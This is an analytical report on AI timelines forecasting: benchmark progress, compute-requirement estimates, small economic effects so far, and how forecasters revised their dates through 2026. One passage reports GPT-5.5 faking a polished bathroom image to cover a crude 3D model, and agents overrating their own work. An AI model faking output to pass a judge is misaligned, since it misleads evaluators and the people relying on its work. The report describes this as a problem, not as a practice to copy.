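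The best argument that more compute and training data will close the gaps is that earlier gaps have closed quickly. AI agents have long been weak at operating ordinary software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes.

Games show similar progress. According to Epoch AI, the best models struggled to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire, but six months later they won over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. Their training data may include a lot about the game, which is almost ten years old, but Astra also won 35% of games at the hardest setting of a sequel released in 2026. At the hardest settings, the top human players still win about 85% of games in the original, compared with 20% for the best model, and about 95% in the sequel.

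The rise in the Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of how much more compute the remaining freelance projects might take. Suppose effective compute grew 12x between the 2.5% and 41.3% results, and the automation rate follows a logistic curve. Reaching 90% would then take about seven times more effective compute, and 99% about 40 times more. If half of the past improvement, measured on the logistic scale, came from better tools and larger budgets, 99% would take roughly 1,700 times more. These estimates would be far too low if some projects need an ability that today's methods don't produce.

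The case that models lack some abilities is strongest for judging the quality of work. Astra mistook a fault in its own experiment for a discovery, and Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The Center for AI Safety noticed that agents overrated their own work on freelance projects. It also built an AI judge, calibrated on earlier models, to replace its human evaluators. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom. The picture was supposed to show its 3D model, which was crude, but an evaluator could notice this only by opening the 3D file.

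If a judge accepts fake pictures, reinforcement learning with that judge may teach a model to fake them. More compute would make the model better at faking pictures without making it a better architect. Developers can pay people to judge the work instead, but that is slow and expensive. In some fields, even experts have to wait months to learn whether a decision was good.

Some evidence weighs against this pessimism. The AI judge greatly overestimated the newer models but still ranked the models in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Training mainly requires knowing which of several attempts is better, so a judge that scores too generously could still be useful. However, ranking whole models is easier than ranking two attempts at the same project, because errors on individual projects partly average out. The critic that reviewed each draft also improved the results, though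 it was itself an AI agent.

A low score alone isn't good evidence of a missing ability. It would have been a mistake in October 2025 to conclude from the 2.5% automation rate that current methods would never produce professional freelance work. Results for each kind of project over several generations of models would be more informative. If scores for animation and data analysis rose while music transcription stayed at zero, that would suggest a specific obstacle, though more training data on music might still remove it.

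AI could transform the world through what it does well, even if it always does some tasks badly. Amdahl's law counts only the time saved on work that people already do, but the strongest version of this view also includes results that nobody had managed to produce, such as the Yang–Mills proof. If AI could produce comparable results in fields with large practical benefits, progress could be very fast even if people had to handle the tasks it does badly.

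The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks AI's economic impact will become more concentrated. Its GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where it expects the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, biology, finance, cybersecurity and AI's own improvement. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) explains that the firm deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate, and notes that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to justify using for many tasks. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, calls the same model "jagged AGI", meaning human-level general intelligence with gaps (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

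Mathematics is a favourable case for this argument, though. The finished proof is the whole product, and a computer can check it without a physical experiment. A new drug needs trials on people, and a new chip has to be made in a factory. AI research is somewhere between mathematics and these fields. Many of its experiments run entirely on computers and produce a number, but deciding which result is worth pursuing takes the kind of judgement that Epoch found weak.

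The rapid rise in freelance and computer-use scores is evidence that more compute and data will close most gaps, at least for digital work with a clear brief. It is much weaker evidence about work where good judgement takes months to recognise. If the target includes all cognitive tasks, it is therefore reasonable to keep a substantial probability on very high compute requirements, even after lowering the typical estimate. For AI research, this uncertainty applies only to the few difficult tasks that nobody can work around.

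### Why are the economic effects still small?

If AI can already do so much, its effects should eventually show up in economic statistics. Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the stock market boom. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to simulate the economy without the extra investment. By the third quarter of 2026, that investment was worth 1.3% of output, but the United States imported most of the equipment, and imports don't add to its output.

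These percentages measure the effect of spending money on AI and of shareholders feeling richer. Furman leaves productivity out of the simulation, so they would be about the same if the data centres did nothing useful. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve staff reached a similar conclusion about productivity in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. So far they see small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on jobs, and they think the recent rise in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI's spread. They did most of the analysis in June, months before Fable 5.2 came out.

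A small economic gain from AI can reflect either weak AI or slow adoption. Suppose wages make up half of output. If a fifth of workers use AI and it saves them 10% of their time, output rises by about 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1%, provided they use the saved time productively. Output rises by the same amount if only 4% of workers use AI but it saves them half their time. With full adoption, the AI that saves 10% of workers' time would add 5% to output, and the one that saves half would add 25%.

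People who want to adopt AI quickly provide better evidence. Epoch AI's researchers know the models well and have good reason to hand over their work, yet they rejected almost everything the models produced. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be one reason AI's economic effects have been small, since someone still has to find and fix each mistake in a job that is two-thirds right. AI companies are also eager users. METR tentatively found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, which suggests that the benefits can be large where adoption is quick and the work suits AI.

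Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* adds that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. That could reflect either habit or the models' limits. Slow adoption probably explains much of the missing effect in well-defined work such as data analysis, where models are already fairly good. But it can't explain why Epoch's staff sent back the models' graphics and research plans.

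Limited ability may also partly explain slow adoption. Companies now have to reorganise work around AI, give it the right files and check its output. A system that could do everything a remote worker does would need far less of this, because it could learn the job from colleagues and help reorganise the work. Legal rules, distrust and existing contracts would still delay its adoption, but probably not for as long as they delay adoption of a tool that gets two-thirds of a job right.

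The small economic effects are therefore good evidence that no widely available model can readily do all cognitive tasks, though Epoch's test shows this more directly. They are much weaker evidence about how far away such a model is. If a company trained one tomorrow, its effects might not appear in economic statistics for a year or more. A forecaster who waited for those statistics would date the economic effect correctly but overestimate the compute needed to train the model.

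## How have forecasters revised their estimates since 2023?

In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, three forecasters tried to work out why they disagreed about when AI would be able to replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median estimate of four years, Ajeya Cotra gave 13, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave 40.

### The disagreement in 2023

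Kokotajlo said his distribution for the compute required was centred a few orders of magnitude below Cotra's. He put less weight on comparisons with the brain and thought a model would need only a little training on long tasks. He gave the example of 100 trillion data points of predicting what comes next, plus at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each. If each short data point lasts one subjective second, each part comes to 1e14 seconds, so the long tasks only double the total and the effective horizon is two seconds. His expectation of a short effective horizon has held up well for checkable work. The training of DeepSeek-R1 and Composer 2.5 implies effective horizons of about one to seven seconds, while the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor was 8.8 hours.

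Cotra replied that she now agreed with both of his points and had already moved in this direction in 2022. She still expected transformative AI to require more compute than he did, because models learned new skills poorly from a few examples and behaved erratically on unusual inputs. Companies had also built fewer useful products from them than she had expected. Kokotajlo doubted that it would take four orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-4 to get AI that could do a remote OpenAI engineer's job at ten times the speed. Cotra thought four was roughly right.

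Cotra's estimate of four orders of magnitude above GPT-4 comes to about 6e29 2022-FLOP. If algorithms improve 3x a year, Claude Fable 5.0 is still about a factor of 25 below that, so Cotra could still be right. But in the AI Futures Project's model, GPT-5 already had 10,000 times GPT-4's effective compute, and it could not replace an engineer. By that measure, even Cotra's estimate was too low, and Kokotajlo's was further off.

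They also disagreed about how far developers would get just by spending more. Cotra expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, after which growth would slow because it would require new chip factories. She gave a 25% chance that AI able to replace remote workers would arrive before this slowdown, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Because of the slowdown, a small difference in the compute requirement could mean a large difference in dates. Grok 4's training run cost about $490 million in 2025, so the slowdown may come later than Cotra expected.

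Erdil's doubts were more general. He gave a 50% chance that a model like Davidson's captured most of what mattered, in which case he would roughly agree with Cotra. Otherwise he saw no clear path to such AI and defaulted to much longer timelines, with a one-in-three chance of more than 75 years. In his median scenario, training runs reached 1e28 to 1e30 FLOP within five to ten years and then ran into supply limits. He did not expect even 1e30 FLOP to let AI replace people at most economic tasks.

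In November 2026, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation, compared with his 2023 median of about 2065 for remote jobs, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He also gave about a 20% chance that rapid AI self-improvement (an intelligence explosion) would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

In 2023, Erdil said he would revise his views substantially if a model trained on some kinds of video game could become decent at an unfamiliar kind within an hour. Models still seem weak at this sort of learning, but he now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games store, in 2027. His economic forecast, which imagined individual AI companies earning around $30 billion a year by 2033, was also too low. Anthropic's annualised revenue was already in the $10 billion range in early 2026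 and growing tenfold a year (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

### From brains to benchmarks

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) keeps Cotra's brain-based method of setting the compute requirement. Like Davidson's model, it simulates AI taking over a growing share of AI research, which makes algorithms improve faster. With its median parameters, it predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

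A forecaster could move their date a decade earlier without changing their estimate of the compute needed. If today's best models are at 4e28 to 8e28 2022-FLOP and effective compute grows 12x a year, developers will reach even Davidson's requirement of 1e36 in under seven years, around 2033.

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo now works, thinks brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record. In about 2000, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted general AI in the late 2020s. But the project bases its own compute requirement on trends in AI's benchmark performance instead of the brain, because it thought these trends were better evidence by 2025. Its December 2025 model uses METR's time horizons to estimate the compute needed for an Automated Coder, AI that can replace a leading project's whole coding staff. The project's earlier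 model also extrapolated time horizons, but more crudely.

The simplest version of the calculation has three steps. A forecaster first guesses what time horizon an Automated Coder needs and counts the doublings from today's best model. Multiplying by the doubling time gives a date. Multiplying that wait by the growth of effective compute gives the remaining gap:

gap = log₂(H/h) × d × g

H is the time horizon needed, h is today's, d is the doubling time in years, and g is the growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude a year.

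In April 2026 Kokotajlo changed two of these inputs. He shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, because newer models had kept to the faster trend. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The table shows what each change does if the best model's 80% horizon is one hour, a year of work is 2,000 hours, and effective compute grows 12x a year:

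| Inputs | Doublings needed | Gap (orders of magnitude) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old: 3-year horizon, doubling every 5.5 months | 12.6 | 6.2 |
| Shorter horizon only | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| Faster doubling only | 12.6 | 4.5 |
| Both changes | 11.0 | 3.9 |

Together they lower the requirement about 180-fold. The project's full model gives smaller gaps because it allows later doublings to be easier than earlier ones. The faster doubling of time horizons lowers the requirement only if effective compute kept growing at the same rate. If time horizons grew faster because effective compute did, the requirement is unchanged and developers reach it sooner.

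### Coding uplift and revenue

By August the project's forecasters were less satisfied with time horizons, partly because it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate the requirement and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work.

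Their simple uplift model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1x means that AI doesn't help at all, so subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution. The time remaining is:

months = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at full coding automation, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2x for u, 20x for U and five months for D, which give 21 months to full coding automation. At 12x a year, effective compute would grow about 80-fold in that time. If it starts at 4e28 to 8e28 2022-FLOP, the requirement for an Automated Coder would be about 3e30 to 6e30 2022-FLOP.

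Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Inputs | Months | Gap (orders of magnitude) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | 1.9 |
| 32x needed instead of 20x | 25 | 2.2 |
| Uplift of 1.2x today | 33 | 3.0 |
| Uplift of 4x today | 13 | 1.2 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 | 1.3 |

The uplift needed at the end has little effect on the forecast, which is one reason the AI Futures Project prefers this method. Today's uplift and the doubling time matter more, and the evidence for both is weak. Between Anthropic's two staff surveys, uplift minus one rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The two surveys are also hard to compare because the first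 figure is a median among people chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code, while the second is a geometric mean.

In the full model, a forecaster enters today's uplift, its doubling time, and an assumption about how much coding tasks vary in difficulty. The model then calculates the effective compute at which AI alone could do all coding tasks, allowing for AI speeding up its own development along the way.

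The revenue method is similar. So far the leading AI developer's annual revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A forecaster guesses what the developer's annual revenue would be when an Automated Coder arrives, converts the increase into index points, and converts those into effective compute. If that revenue were 30 times today's, the index would have to rise by 15 × log₁₀(30), or about 22 points. At the project's rate of 15 points a year, this would take about a year and a half, during which effective compute would grow by 1.6 orders of magnitude.

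This is probably the least direct of the three methods, because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers. The project expects revenue growth to slow from tenfold to between five- and sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, the gap in the same example is about two orders of magnitude.

### What changed, and why

| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Revision | Main cause |
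| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project's model | Full automation of coding | 2027–2028 to 2032 | New modelling of how AI speeds up research |
| March 2026 | Cotra | Longest METR time horizon by the end of 2026 | 24 hours to over 100 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons, and a shorter horizon needed |
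| April 2026 | Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | slightly earlier | Uplift and revenue methods added |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | even odds before 2029 to likely in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |
| 2023 to November 2026 | Erdil | Remote jobs, then full automation | about 2065 to 2040 | Not fully comparable, because the milestone changed |

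Timelines lengthened in December 2025 mostly because the project changed its model. It had concluded that AI would speed up research less before fully automating coding than its earlier model had assumed. This slowed the growth of effective compute in the simulations but gave no reason to raise the compute requirement. Kokotajlo largely followed the model, despite his intuition that an Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away. Lifland added about a year and a half to the model's date, mainly to allow for unnoticed errors and possible data shortages.

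METR's November finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, contradicted this change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the project's most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

They then reran the model and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace all of a company's human researchers, was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

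The February date treats the 1.7x as known, but METR would not have been surprised by a true pace anywhere from 1.3x to 3x the historical rate. METR also said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. If the August forecast was right to give a large speed-up a 4% chance, and METR's result was ten times as likely if the speed-up was large as if it was small, the probability of a large speed-up would rise to 29%. A bigger update is reasonable because the August model didn't deserve that much trust, but the filtered simulations are still the wrong ones to use if the speed-up was really 1.3x.

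The project also estimates timelines by comparing actual progress with *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario describing a path to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, between the project's old and new forecasts.

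### The case for longer timelines

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but later in November he argued that people were updating too quickly. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the step after that, because AI would need data from fields where feedback is scarce. A forecaster who accepts this view might lower their estimate of the compute needed to automate AI research without changing their estimate for all cognitive tasks.

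He also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more compute for experiments, because a company should do that when AI makes them more productive. By Redwood Research's formula, doubling experiment compute would speed up progress 1.24x without any help from AI. Staff polls at Anthropic put the speed-up of individual work at 12x in October, but Tadepalli finds even 7x implausible, because it would mean the company would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than its best models. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up only 30%, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3x.

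If both of his points are right, the same formula gives an overall speed-up of about 1.4x, just inside METR's range. That would still be a real acceleration, but less than half of it would come from AI. His argument depends on how much experiment compute Anthropic added, which isn't public.

Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence. Its Gemini models now compete with the best public models, although many observers had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead by using stronger internal models for research. He grants that DeepMind may still be behind on internal models.

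Naam (2026) raises a different objection, to the time-horizon method, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's own research tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Naam finds that the difference is growing.

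A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months and effective compute grows 12x a year, five doublings add 1.8 orders of magnitude to the requirement. The full increase applies to anyone who thinks an Automated Coder needs a one-year horizon on real work. Forecasters who chose one year because they knew METR's tasks are easier than real ones have already allowed for some of it.

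Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, still holds that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that, barring some future discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument is about the delay between training a system and its effects on the economy, so it could hold however much compute transformative AI requires.

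People who expected fast progress have mostly been more accurate recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These results are a good reason to distrust slow forecasts of the next year or two. They are weaker evidence about the last and hardest tasks, because forecasts about those tasks have not yet been tested.

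### How independent are the forecasts?

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave nearly the same date for an Automated Coder, and this made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three. The project's forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his. All three methods also use the same estimate of how fast effective compute grows, so an error in that estimate would shift all three dates in the same direction.

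Different forecasters also rely on much of the same evidence. Kokotajlo's estimate of today's uplift uses Anthropic's staff survey, METR's developer study and a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model to argue for the opposite conclusion. Cotra works at METR, though not on its study of Anthropic. In her post about that study, she thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help or comments. In 2023 Kokotajlo started from Davidson's extension of Cotra's framework, and Erdil was working on newer versions of Davidson's model.

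Agreement among forecasters is less informative when they rely on the same evidence. If n equally uncertain forecasts have errors with a correlation of r, their average is as precise as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Six forecasts with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasts. Nobody has measured the correlation among these forecasts, but several of the November revisions followed from a single report with most of its key evidence redacted.

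The forecasters still disagree about the same evidence. In April, Lifland's date for an Automated Coder was two years later than Kokotajlo's, although they use the same model. The AI Futures Project attributes this mostly to intuition. Extrapolating from recent coding agents, Kokotajlo feels that coding will be fully automated in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland expects it to take longer. Kokotajlo also argues that AI needs to handle only fairly long tasks, as long as its time horizon then grows faster than the length of the tasks it has to do.

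### Did anyone lower the requirement?

Kokotajlo's cut from a three-year to a one-year horizon is the clearest case. In the simple calculation above, it lowers the requirement for an Automated Coder by a factor of four to six, depending on the doubling time. A Redwood Research author made a related change, coming to expect much better performance on huge software tasks that are easy to check. The author predicted 50% time horizons of years to decades on such tasks by the end of 2026, but far shorter ones at 90% reliability. If companies can turn much of their coding into such tasks, they could automate it with less capable models than forecasters had assumed.

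METR's November estimate could also support a lower compute requirement. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index now speeds up research more than earlier points did. If this pattern continues, AI research would be fully automated at a lower score, and so with less effective compute. But the estimate also implies that effective compute is growing faster, which may account for most of the change in their forecast dates. The evidence doesn't yet show how much each effect contributed.

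Erdil may have changed his date without changing his mind about compute. If effective compute grew by just half an order of magnitude a year from now on, it would reach about 2e35 2022-FLOP by 2040, so he could still believe that 1e30 FLOP is far too little.

Forecasters who switch to a different milestone can also appear to have changed their estimate of the compute requirement. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 or 2116 for human-level AI, depending on the definition. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can double or triple their median by changing the definition. For example, she defines a milestone called "adequacy", well below her definition of full automation, which AI would reach once it could make any progress at all without people.
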